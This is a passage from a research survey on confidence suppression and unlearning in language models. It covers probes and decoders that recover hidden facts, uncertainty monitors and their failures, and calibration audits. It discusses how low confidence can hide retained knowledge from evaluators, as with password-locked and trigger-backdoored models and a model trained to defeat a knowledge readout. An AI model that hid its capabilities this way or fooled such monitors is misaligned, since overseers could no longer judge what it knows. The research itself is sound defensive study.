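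The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. The probe's training set had 1,000 easy questions, half about science and half about common sense, and each original model got over 90% of them right. One way of damaging the copy was gradient ascent on 11,679 science questions, with a low learning rate and early stopping, which kept the copy far from the point where entropy collapses. The other was dropout, which randomly switched off parts of the layers that pass information between tokens.

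The hard questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows results for probes applied to the model's internal state just after the answer. The "ordinary" probe was trained on the undamaged model.

| Test and model (accuracy) | ECE, ordinary | ECE, gradient ascent | ECE, dropout | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, gradient ascent | AUROC, dropout |
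|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama (24.7%) | 0.551 | 0.306 | 0.179 | 0.685 | 0.532 | 0.624 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 (55.1%) | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
| GPQA, Gemma (32.3%) | 0.610 | 0.324 | 0.533 | 0.486 | 0.417 | 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama (36.6%) | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.100 | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 (68.0%) | 0.261 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.655 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma (52.6%) | 0.406 | 0.176 | 0.274 | 0.732 | 0.676 | 0.694 |

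Calibration error fell in every row. If we also count the probes that read the state before the answer, the Brier score improved in 10 of 12 cases with gradient ascent and in 11 of 12 with dropout. The probes also transferred to open mathematics problems, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.523 to 0.387 with gradient ascent and to 0.184 with dropout.

The AUROC results are much weaker. Gradient ascent improved the ranking of answers in only 4 of the 12 cases, and dropout improved it in 6. Most of the gain therefore came from reporting lower confidence in general, which Hager and colleagues compare to ordinary recalibration without any hard questions.

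On GPQA, neither the ordinary probe that read Llama's state before the answer nor the dropout probe did better than a constant prediction would have. The ordinary probe had an ECE of 0.728 and a Brier score of 0.719, while predicting 97.5% for every question would have scored 0.728 and 0.716. The dropout probe scored 0.275 and 0.267, while predicting 52% for every question would have scored 0.275 and 0.262.

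Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained a probe to recognize ambiguous questions, using labels that didn't indicate whether the model was right. On internal states from before the answer, this probe had a lower (better) Brier score than the gradient ascent probe in four of six cases. On states from after the answer, the gradient ascent probe had the better score in all six, so the evidence for a real resemblance is strongest there.

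The resemblance also depends on the method used to damage the model. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-3B, with 200 hard and 200 easy questions, gradient ascent cut the probe's calibration error from 0.230 to 0.077 and raised its AUROC from 0.687 to 0.748. RMU cut the error to 0.172 but left AUROC about the same (0.679). NPO made both worse, at 0.266 and 0.611. The test was run to choose a method, and only one setting each is reported for RMU and NPO, so it's weak evidence about either in general.

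The probe eventually transfers less well as damage increases. As dropout in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4% to 24%, the average cosine similarity between the damaged model's internal states and the original model's fell from 0.906 to 0.493 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles). Over the same range, the probe's Brier score first improved and then got worse.

The dropout probe was also poorly calibrated on easy questions. Phi-4 got 97.9% of a set of grade-school science questions right, but the dropout probe's ECE on them was 0.181, against 0.008 for the ordinary probe. With accuracy that high, nearly all of its calibration error must be underconfidence. The gradient ascent probe did much better, at 0.014.

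Two inferences seem to follow. Confidence suppression could help developers build uncertainty monitors, because a deliberately weakened copy of a strong model supplies examples of failure that the original no longer does. But if a probe responds the same way to induced and real uncertainty, a monitor built on it may not distinguish the two. It could indicate that a model has no knowledge of a virus when training has only lowered the model's confidence.

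The second inference is weaker than the first. Hager and colleagues only trained their probe on a suppressed model and ran it on an unaltered model's real failures, while the direct test would be to train on the real failures and run the probe on the suppressed model. Even if one probe gives similar readings for induced uncertainty and real ignorance, a classifier trained on examples of both might separate them easily, especially after RMU, which pushes the internal states for all hazardous text towards a single point. Unlearning for safety also usually changes a model far more than this deliberately gentle training did.

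### Knowledge behind a quiet output

Besides reading a model's uncertainty from its internal states, researchers can look there for the suppressed knowledge itself. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that a fact can disappear from a model's output but remain in its internal states, and they support this with two bounds.

Let S be the fact, R the last internal state before the output, C the text so far and Z the next token. The output layer multiplies R by a matrix W to get the token scores. Now pick a direction v in the space of internal states. Suppose the state's position along v is μ_S, which depends on the fact, plus normally distributed noise with variance τ². Then:

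I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ_S)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. N is a measure of spread called entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. ε measures how much a step along v changes the differences between token scores. If a step along v raises every score by the same amount, ε is zero and the output doesn't change.

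For example, let μ_S be normally distributed with a variance of 4, with τ² = 1 and ε = 0.05. The state then contains at least 0.80 nats of information about the fact, and the next token contains at most 0.01. The first bound depends on the layers that produce R, and the second depends on the output layer. Training can therefore make the next token nearly uninformative about the fact by changing only W, which leaves the representation intact.

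This proves that such a model can exist, but actual unlearning may work differently, since most methods change weights throughout the network. The first bound is also uninformative when the fact, such as a year, can take only values from a fixed list, because N is then zero and the bound shows only that the information isn't negative. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid this by treating meaning as continuous. The argument still holds for a fixed list, because a state can clearly separate the values while the output ignores them.

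To see what real models do, they trained a new output layer, or decoder, for each internal layer of several unlearned models. They trained each decoder to produce the forgotten answers on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. They used TOFU, WMDP's biology questions rewritten as open-ended questions, and a set of news articles from MUSE.

On TOFU, nearly all the methods left models that leaked more from their internal states than from their outputs. On the news articles, the models reproduced almost none of the original text, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of it from several layers. When asked in which year a certain party took place, the model answered 2004 after NPO and 2000 after a variant called SimNPO, instead of answering that it did not know. Decoders three layers before the last produced the right year, 2005, in both cases.

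The decoders recovered more after RMU than after NPO, even though RMU's accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions was lower (31.2% against 42.5%). The probes in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which only had to choose among four options, had recovered little after RMU. The decoder results support the earlier suspicion that RMU hides knowledge from simple readings, such as the one in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, without removing it.

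It is harder to tell how much the decoders extract from the model and how much they learn from their own training. For a model the size of Llama-2-7B, the decoder has about 131 million trainable weights, which is a lot for a probe. The TOFU test questions concern the same 20 authors as the training questions, so a decoder that learns an author's nationality from one answer can use it in another. Separating the two would require a control that is missing here, a decoder trained in the same way on a model that never learned the material. A model can also score well by guessing, as Shukla and Modi's retrained model did on authors it had never seen.

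Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, PARS, which keeps training such decoders during unlearning and rewards the model for making them fail. On TOFU, the score for leaking facts in ordinary answers was 26.7 for the original model, 18.6 after NPO and 13.0 after PARS. In their introduction, Reisizadeh and colleagues call the TOFU result perfect forgetting, which doesn't match the 13.0 in their table. After brief retraining on some of the forgotten material, the NPO and PARS models both scored 20.4.

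PARS may also overshoot. On a measure of how familiar the forget-set text looks to the model, the original model scored −1.8, the NPO model −3.6 and the PARS model −104.6. The paper treats lower scores as better, but a score that far from normal could show an outsider which text the developer tried to hide. Zhai and colleagues accepted a milder form of this problem.

Suppressed knowledge can reappear without a decoder when a user samples answers repeatedly. *Leak@k* found this for almost every method it tested.

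### Related facts, weighed by confidence

Someone can also infer a forgotten fact from related facts the model retains. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the one on hidden states.

They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct forget 200 facts each, drawn from a database of links between people, places and organizations. For each forgotten fact, they searched for chains of up to three related facts that might imply it. They asked the model whether each related fact was true, with the options Yes, No and Unknown, then adjusted the answer probabilities with a fitted temperature and calculated their entropy. A related fact counted as known if the model chose Yes and the entropy was at most 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even split between two options. Another language model, o4-mini, was given only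 the known facts and their confidence levels, and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the forgotten fact.

The unlearning looked more effective than it was when tested only with direct questions. Including the related facts lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20% in most cases, and by over 30% in more than half. For NPO on Llama, with low-rank adapters and facts written as sentences, the score fell from 0.181 to 0.010, on a scale where 1 means the fact can no longer be inferred at all.

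One forgotten fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Its entropy rose from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, so it passed the direct test. But the model still assigned a high probability to the firm being known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512 bits, so at least 88%) and to that company owning Brookfield Place (0.441 bits, so at least 90%). Together, these links make the forgotten fact a good guess, though they don't prove it, since the firm may not have designed every building the company owns.

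In the same example, uncertainty spread to the two related facts, although neither was a target. Their entropies rose about fourfold, from 0.134 and 0.110 bits before unlearning. When Wei and colleagues required more confidence before counting a link, unlearning appeared more effective, because the stricter rule excluded low-confidence links that had been helping the judge.

All of this depends on the probabilities being calibrated. Shukla and Modi's results show that unlearning can itself change calibration, so a temperature that suits the original model may give miscalibrated probabilities for the altered one.

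*Making LLMs Truly Forget* applies the idea to the larger Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts about Harry Potter characters. It rates a chain of facts by its least certain link, and also searches for chains in the internal states. A tool that translates states from the middle layers into words found related names that hadn't appeared in the model's output. For Gemma, this search raised the share of forgotten facts with at least one valid chain from 76% to 93%.

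Unlearning every fact in those chains was too destructive. With gradient ascent, Gemma's forgetting score reached a perfect 1.000, but its reasoning score fell from 0.814 to zero, and it kept its original answer on none of the neighboring facts. The paper's alternative selects the set of facts that breaks every chain and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. With this method, Gemma's forgetting score was 0.690 and its reasoning score was 0.698, and it kept its original answer on 90.5% of neighboring facts.

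Lowering confidence in one fact can raise or lower confidence in related facts. The forgetting score measures damage to the supporting chains, and the baseline, gradient ascent on the target facts alone, scored 0.552 on Gemma and 0.799 on Qwen. The models had therefore lost much of their confidence in related facts, or now gave wrong answers about them, even though those facts were not in the forget set. With low-rank adapters on Qwen, several methods scored below zero, which means that confidence in the supporting facts rose.

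### Stated confidence follows a different direction

A model's stated confidence often disagrees with its internal signals. To find out why, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on models' internal states. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

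The near-right angle between the accuracy and confidence probes is weak evidence that the two signals are separate. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and probes with such weights can still make correlated predictions. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of ten directions. Removing the ten that best predicted stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its predictive power, and removing the ten that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99%. The strongest correlation between the two groups was 0.40, so the signals are largely separate but not independent.

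The result also changes with the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar also measured each direction as the difference between the average states in high and low cases. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine reached +0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to the reasoning disturbing the rating, but the prompt they print asks for the rating first, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning when it gave the number.

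Steering Llama-3.1-8B by adding or subtracting the stated-confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45.3% to as low as 18.2% or as high as 85.8%. A direction derived only from mathematics had similar effects on general knowledge questions, so suppression that works through this direction would probably lower stated confidence on every subject unless it were applied only to the chosen subject.

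Miao and Ungar also used this separation to improve calibration. They used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ECE on mathematics fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. This probably means that training a model to suppress confidence could lower its stated confidence and leave its internal signal of accuracy mostly intact, or do the opposite. A developer who measured only one of the two could miss the change.

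### Lowering confidence only where an error is likely

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lower a model's stated confidence only when a probe predicts that its answer is wrong, rather than suppressing confidence on a whole topic. Their models solved mathematics problems and then output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B output "yes" 97.5% of the time.

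The method acts after the model has written its answer, while it processes the fixed text that leads to the yes or no. A probe at layer 18 estimates the chance p that a "yes" would be wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the method rescales the output z of each attention head (a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens) in the next four layers:

z′ = (1 + (g − 1) × p) × z

Each head has its own learned factor g. If p is below 0.5, nothing changes. Training sets the factors to turn wrong "yes" readouts into "no" while keeping correct ones, with a penalty for moving g away from 1.

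Li and colleagues tried this at the last token before the yes or no, and also at the five tokens before that one together.

| Model and position | Wrong "yes" changed to "no" | Right "yes" changed to "no" | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 82.2% | 10.8% | 21.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 21.9% | 9.2% |
| Gemma3-4B, last token | 52.5% | 11.6% | 26.3% | 16.9% |
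| Gemma3-4B, five earlier tokens | 9.5% | 0.7% | 26.3% | 23.6% |

On Qwen, intervening at the last token corrected more errors than intervening earlier, but it gave worse calibration and did twice the damage. Adding a fixed direction to the states without scaling individual heads changed almost nothing. Gemma's results were weaker, which is consistent with its probes being worse at separating wrong from right "yes" answers.

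The damage rates look small partly because right answers are common. Suppose 750 of 1,000 confident answers are right, as Qwen's ECE roughly implies. The last-token version would then change about 206 wrong readouts and 81 right ones, so 28% of the new "no" readouts would be for correct answers. With the earlier tokens, the share would be 19%. Sending every "no" to a person for checking would waste some of that person's time but catch most of the confident errors.

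This works for a yes-or-no field on mathematics problems, and Li and colleagues haven't tried it on free text or other subjects. Still, the result shows that lowering confidence can improve calibration a good deal when the method targets errors. With hazardous knowledge, the aim is nearly the opposite, because the correct answers most need suppressing. Lowering confidence by topic will make the model underconfident wherever it is still accurate, while targeting errors would leave it as confident as before in an accurate answer about a dangerous virus.

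## Tests of uncertainty monitors and abstention

An uncertainty monitor uses an estimate of a model's uncertainty to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or send it to a person. Wen and colleagues describe an ideal system with separate scores for answerability, confidence and harm, in which a zero on any one blocks the reply. Confidence suppression mixes a judgment about harm into the confidence score. A system that logs its reasons might then record that it blocked an answer about a virus because the model lacked knowledge, when the actual reason was harm.

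### Three designs

The simplest monitor is a confidence threshold. It releases an answer if the model's confidence is at least τ, a value chosen in advance on questions with known answers. The confidence can be a token probability, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, or a number the model states.

A monitor based on semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates:

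SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of samples in group c, and a high semantic entropy triggers a check. If eight of ten samples name Paris and two name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. It is zero if all ten agree and 1.61 nats if they fall into five equal groups.

A probe needs only one pass through the model, but it also needs labeled training questions and access to the model's internal states.

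### How well monitors work on ordinary models

Confidence thresholds can remove many errors, but they can also reject many correct answers. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and had it state its confidence. When the system accepted nearly every answer, 23.6% were wrong. With a higher threshold, it accepted 63.7% of the answers, and 9.4% of those were wrong. These figures imply that about half of the rejected answers were right.

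Ortiz then cut the number of video frames from about 18 to 6. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that the model doesn't recognize when it lacks information. But at the same threshold, the share of accepted answers fell to 53.7%, while the error rate was still about 9%. Confidence must therefore have dropped on some of the questions that had become harder.

Confident errors are a problem for all three designs. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for them on facts that a model knows. They took questions that the model answered correctly every time, asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a request in a childlike tone, and kept the cases where the answer was now wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure,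 they found the threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the confident side.

Models trained to follow instructions did worse. About 20% of the base Mistral-7B's errors had a confidence of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Many of the same confident errors appeared in two different settings, so they weren't just noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random selections of errors. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes these errors from confident errors due to wrong or incomplete knowledge, which counterfactual tuning deliberately creates.

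The failures can matter most where errors are most harmful. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm. They measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option over repeated samples, which is close to semantic entropy with the options as the groups.

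Without reference material, the models' average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. They made high-risk errors on 12.0% of the questions, and their confidence was at least 80% in two thirds of those cases. When they received a report compiled by a search system, their accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but their average confidence in high-risk errors also rose, to 93.0%. Comparing the models' answers would also have missed some of these errors, because more than half of the models chose a high-risk option on each of the 15 worst questions.

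Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, find that semantic entropy becomes less effective as answers get longer, because it ignores how similar the answers are within a group and how far apart the groups are. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, trace some of its failures to the use of probabilities after softmax, and get better results with the raw scores from before softmax.

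Probes aren't clearly more accurate. The ordinary probes that Hager and colleagues tested on hard questions had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. Such probes already make many errors, and confidence suppression could add more.

### Why the order of answers matters

Selective prediction is the practice of answering only when confident. Researchers judge it by coverage, the share of answers that the system accepts, and risk, the error rate among accepted answers. A good monitor achieves low risk at high coverage.

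Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first three answers are right and the last two are wrong. A system that accepts the three most confident answers has an accuracy of 100% on them. If training lowers the second answer's confidence to 0.3 without changing the answer, the system instead accepts the answers at 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6. A wrong answer has replaced a right one, so accuracy falls to 67%, even though the model still answers three of the five questions correctly.

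By contrast, a system with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would accept two answers instead of three. Both would be right, so risk would stay at zero, but coverage would fall from 60% to 40%. Suppression is therefore more dangerous when a system must answer a set share of questions, or when its staff can check only a set number, than when it can withhold any number of answers.

If training instead made the second answer wrong and raised its confidence to 0.97, that answer would rank first, and no threshold could exclude it without also rejecting every other answer.

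Halving all five confidences would not change their order. A system that takes the top three would still pick the same answers, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would reject everything until someone lowered the threshold. Uniform suppression is therefore fairly easy to repair, but suppression by topic is harder because it moves some right answers below wrong answers on other subjects.

### Evidence from label smoothing

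Label smoothing, a common way to train classifiers, shows that lowering confidence can damage this order. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 on the right label. Label smoothing takes a fraction α of that and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

target = (1 − α) × original label + α / K

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with and without label smoothing, changing nothing else. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy, but it consistently made the models worse at rejecting their own errors, and stronger smoothing had a larger effect. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, every smoothed model could accept at most a tiny share of the images when the error rate had to stay at 1%.

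The damage was greater on unfamiliar material. Xia and colleagues mixed the photographs with sketches of the same objects and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. For one network, ResNet-50, errors among the 9,088 accepted predictions rose from 168 without smoothing to 470 with α at 0.1 and 905 with α at 0.3. Most of the additional errors were on sketches.

Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients. Relative to ordinary training, label smoothing pushes down the score of the model's top label with a force of

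α × (1 − P_error) − α / K

where P_error is the true chance that the top label is wrong. With α at 0.1 and a large number of labels, a prediction that is 95% likely to be right gets a push of about 0.095, and one that is only 40% likely to be right gets about 0.04. If the two started with the same confidence, the better prediction would end up below the worse one.

They also tested a repair that needs no retraining. It divides each prediction's raw scores by their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence. In smoothed models, wrong predictions tend to have higher raw scores than right predictions with the same softmax probability, so the division ranks the wrong ones lower. The repair restored most of the lost performance but made little difference to models trained without smoothing.

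Label smoothing acts on every training example, while unlearning acts mainly on a forget set. Most of these experiments used images, though a small test on film reviews showed the same pattern. Entropy maximization also trains a model towards an even spread of probability, without keeping any preference for the right answer, so it could disturb the order in a similar way. That would depend on the exact loss, because Xia and colleagues' formula applies only to label smoothing.

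Label smoothing often improves calibration because it lowers confidence in models that are usually overconfident, but it also makes their confidence less useful for choosing between answers. A good calibration score, such as the low ECE that Shukla and Modi measured after light unlearning, therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor would still work on the model.

### What a monitor would do after each kind of suppression

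The table gives predictions for the main methods. The last column shows how far experiments have tested them.

| Effect of the training | Confidence threshold | Semantic entropy | Probe for correctness | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads probability over many answers | Flags the answer | High, unless the model always declines | Probably flags the answer | Partly, from confidence over answer options |
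| Collapses probability onto one output | Passes it | Near zero | Hard to predict | Partly, from entropy of the first token |
| Teaches a refusal | Passes the refusal | Near zero | May show that the model could have answered | Only on models that hide knowledge in other ways |
| Teaches a substitute answer | Passes the falsehood | Near zero if the substitutes agree | Probably passes it | Partly, and one result disagrees |
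| Scrambles internal states (RMU) | Depends on the scores it produces | Depends on the scores it produces | Probably finds no knowledge | Yes, for one related readout |

When training spreads a model's probability across many answers, a monitor should treat the model as ignorant. Sun and colleagues flattened a model's probabilities in this way, and a confidence threshold would have correctly rejected nearly all of its multiple-choice answers, since it was guessing. But the same model declined most open questions, and it may have given those refusals a high probability. If so, a monitor could classify it as unsure on multiple-choice questions and sure on open ones.

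The spread may also be smaller than the phrase suggests. Xu and colleagues found that unlearned models still put most of their probability on a few tokens at the point where the fact would appear. Whether a monitor flags such an answer depends on the monitor's threshold.

An uncertainty monitor would probably treat a collapsed model's output as certain. In one example in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained with gradient ascent did little but repeat the word "always". If every sample does this, semantic entropy is zero. A person would notice the repetition at once, but an automatic system that checks only uncertainty would release the answer. Gu and colleagues measured a sharp fall in entropy, which supports this prediction, but they didn't run a monitor.

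The same paper gives a case where semantic entropy should do better than token probability. After NPO, the probability of the original answer to a question about an author fell from 0.98 to 0.06, yet the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English," because training had suppressed the original wording but not the fact. A measure based on that wording would suggest that the model had forgotten the fact, while semantic entropy would group the new wordings together and show that the model was still sure.

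A trained refusal should score as confident on any monitor that measures the reply itself, because the model has learned to produce it with high probability. Releasing "I don't know" does little harm in most settings, but if a system relies on low confidence to send questions to an expert, a confident refusal wouldn't trigger the referral. Gu and colleagues found that these refusals often fail when someone rewords the question. A monitor could therefore sample replies to several wordings and check whether they disagree, though this needs testing.

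A substitute answer should look like ordinary knowledge, though the evidence for this is mixed. It is the worst case for a user because nothing prompts them to check it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, WHP+ left an entropy of 1.10 nats, about the same as an even choice between three options, so an entropy threshold would flag many of its answers. This is probably because WHP+ draws on several other people and so gives conflicting substitutes. Counterfactual tuning with a single, consistent false answer should be much harder to detect.

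RMU's effect on a model's outputs is hard to predict, because nothing determines whether the scores it produces are flat or peaked. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the highest raw scores. A monitor that uses raw scores, such as Ma and colleagues' method, might therefore flag RMU models even when one that uses softmax probabilities would not.

### A direct test with an internal readout

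*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* contains the closest match to a direct test. Its readout aims to identify which option a model recognizes as correct, regardless of what the model answers. For each option, it takes the internal state x at the option's last token. It averages the difference between the right option's state and the wrong options' states over questions the model knows, which gives a direction w. On a new question, it scores each option as x · w and counts the highest-scoring option as recognized.

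The monitor compares that option with the model's actual answer:

D = highest score − score of the answer given

Suppose the options score 2.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model picks the third. D is 1.8, which suggests that the model is withholding an answer. If all four options score about the same, D is near zero whichever option the model picks, and the model probably lacks the answer.

The paper tested whether this monitor could separate hidden answers from real ignorance in three models that hide knowledge. One had learned to answer wrongly unless a trigger phrase appeared, and another needed a password to answer correctly. The third had undergone circuit-breaking, a safety method that disrupts a model's internal states when it processes harmful content. The monitor's AUROC was 0.72 on the first model, 0.89 on the password-locked one and 0.85 on the circuit-broken one. Detectors that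 used only the models' outputs scored 0.65, 0.85 and 0.86, in the same order. Combining the two kinds of signal gave 0.93 on the password-locked model and 0.90 on the circuit-broken one, so the internal states contained some information that the outputs didn't.

Recognition of the right option fell sharply on unlearned models. The score for biology questions that the Qwen model never knew was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

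| Model | Training | Questions | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | Biology | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | Biology | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | Biology | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | Biology | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU on cybersecurity only | Biology | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU on cybersecurity only | Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.51 |

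The last two rows suggest that suppression can distort a monitor on other subjects. After training aimed only at cybersecurity, the readout's recognition of right answers on biology questions fell from 0.91 to 0.68, which is a large drop. The model may have lost some biology knowledge, or the knowledge may have become harder to read. Either way, a monitor calibrated before the training would be less reliable afterwards. The paper presents the same rows as evidence that the effect was specific, because biology and chemistry stayed readable while recognition on cybersecurity questions fell to 0.34. These results come from a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

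The low scores are weaker evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which examines gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and "I don't know" training, treats a linear probe's success as a lower bound on what the internal state contains. A probe that beats a suitable baseline shows that information survived, but information may also survive when a probe fails to detect it. Reisizadeh and colleagues, for example, trained larger decoders that recovered facts after RMU. A model can also be trained to defeat the readout. When one model in the paper was trained to hide its recognition, the monitor's score fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer with the trigger.

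This readout tests for knowledge and doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is right, so it is only partial evidence about uncertainty monitors. A fuller test would apply a threshold, semantic entropy and a probe to the same model before and after unlearning, and report risk and coverage for the unlearned topic, closely related topics and unrelated ones.

### Checking whether someone has lowered a model's confidence

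*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a calibration check that a developer or outside auditor can use to test whether a model's low confidence reflects real uncertainty. If training lowers confidence but leaves the answers right, accuracy will be higher than confidence among answers with similar confidence. The auditor chooses a reference set of examples with known answers, and the model gives an answer and a confidence for each. The check groups these predictions by confidence, as ECE does, but instead of averaging the gaps between accuracy and confidence, it raises an alarm if any group's gap exceeds a preset limit.

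A company may not want to reveal its model, and an auditor may not trust the company's figures. The check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the company prove it calculated the result correctly from a fixed model without revealing the model.

Rabanser and colleagues tried the check on classifiers whose confidence they had deliberately lowered on part of the data. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have detected the lowered confidence.

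| Data | Share of data affected | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 |
| Photographs of objects | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Photographs of faces | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Loan applications | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Incomes | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |

The results for loan applications show why the check examines groups separately. After the change, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) was still lower than for the unaltered image classifiers, but the gap in the affected group was more than ten points.

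For photographs of objects, ECE rose by 0.116, though changing the confidence of 1% of the predictions can raise it by at most 0.02. Either the reference set contained many more of the chosen images than the stated share, or the training also changed confidence on images it was meant to leave alone. Rabanser and colleagues don't discuss this, but the second explanation would make it a clear case of targeted suppression spreading.

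The check works only if the reference set covers the affected material, and removing such examples made it less reliable. It also can't establish intent, since a model may be badly calibrated by accident. A developer who lowers confidence on virology for safety would trigger the same alarm as one who lowers it for reasons they want to hide, so disclosing the change beforehand would help. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that outsiders can also distort a model's uncertainty by misusing requests to delete data.

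Rabanser and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the calibration step would carry over to multiple-choice questions for language models. It would flag a model that picks the right option 60% of the time but with only 30% confidence. It would pass Sun and colleagues' flattened model, whose confidence and accuracy were both about 20%. A pass therefore shows that confidence matches current accuracy, but doesn't rule out earlier suppression. The cryptography would be a bigger obstacle. Even for the face classifier, which is tiny compared with language models, it took an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image.

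### When evaluators take low confidence for ignorance

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and a low score can help justify releasing them. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025), a survey, lists accuracy on the forget set as a common measure of unlearning, where lower is better. Some evaluations, such as those by Wei and colleagues and in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, count a fact as known only if entropy is also low.

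Those rules make sense for a model whose confidence nobody has altered, because they exclude lucky guesses. After confidence suppression, they can hide knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.28 and each of three wrong options 0.24 on every question. Its entropy is 1.384 nats, close to the four-option maximum of 1.386, so by that measure the model appears to know nothing. Yet anyone who takes its most likely option will be right every time. An evaluation that samples one answer per question would also miss this knowledge, because a random sample would be right only 28% of the time.

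A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model has lost the relevant information. In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to examine image classifiers after unlearning. This method keeps every label whose probability exceeds a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that the right label was kept for about 95% of unseen calibration images. Among forget-set images that the models now misclassified, the right label was still kept just over half the time on average.

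This doesn't always mean that the training failed. When Shi and colleagues retrained a model without a tenth of its data, the right label was still a candidate for 30.6% of the missing images that the model got wrong. When they left out half of the data, the figure was 57.3%. These models had never seen the missing images, but they had learned from others what cats and ships look like. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on the top answer than evidence that a model has retained the removed data.

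Shi and colleagues propose a replacement measure, which divides how often the set contains the right label by the average size of the set. Lower values count as stronger forgetting. But flattening a model's probabilities can also lower the score without removing any knowledge. In the four-option example above, a model whose set contained only the right answer would score 1. After flattening, all four options would normally stay in the set, and the score would fall to 0.25.

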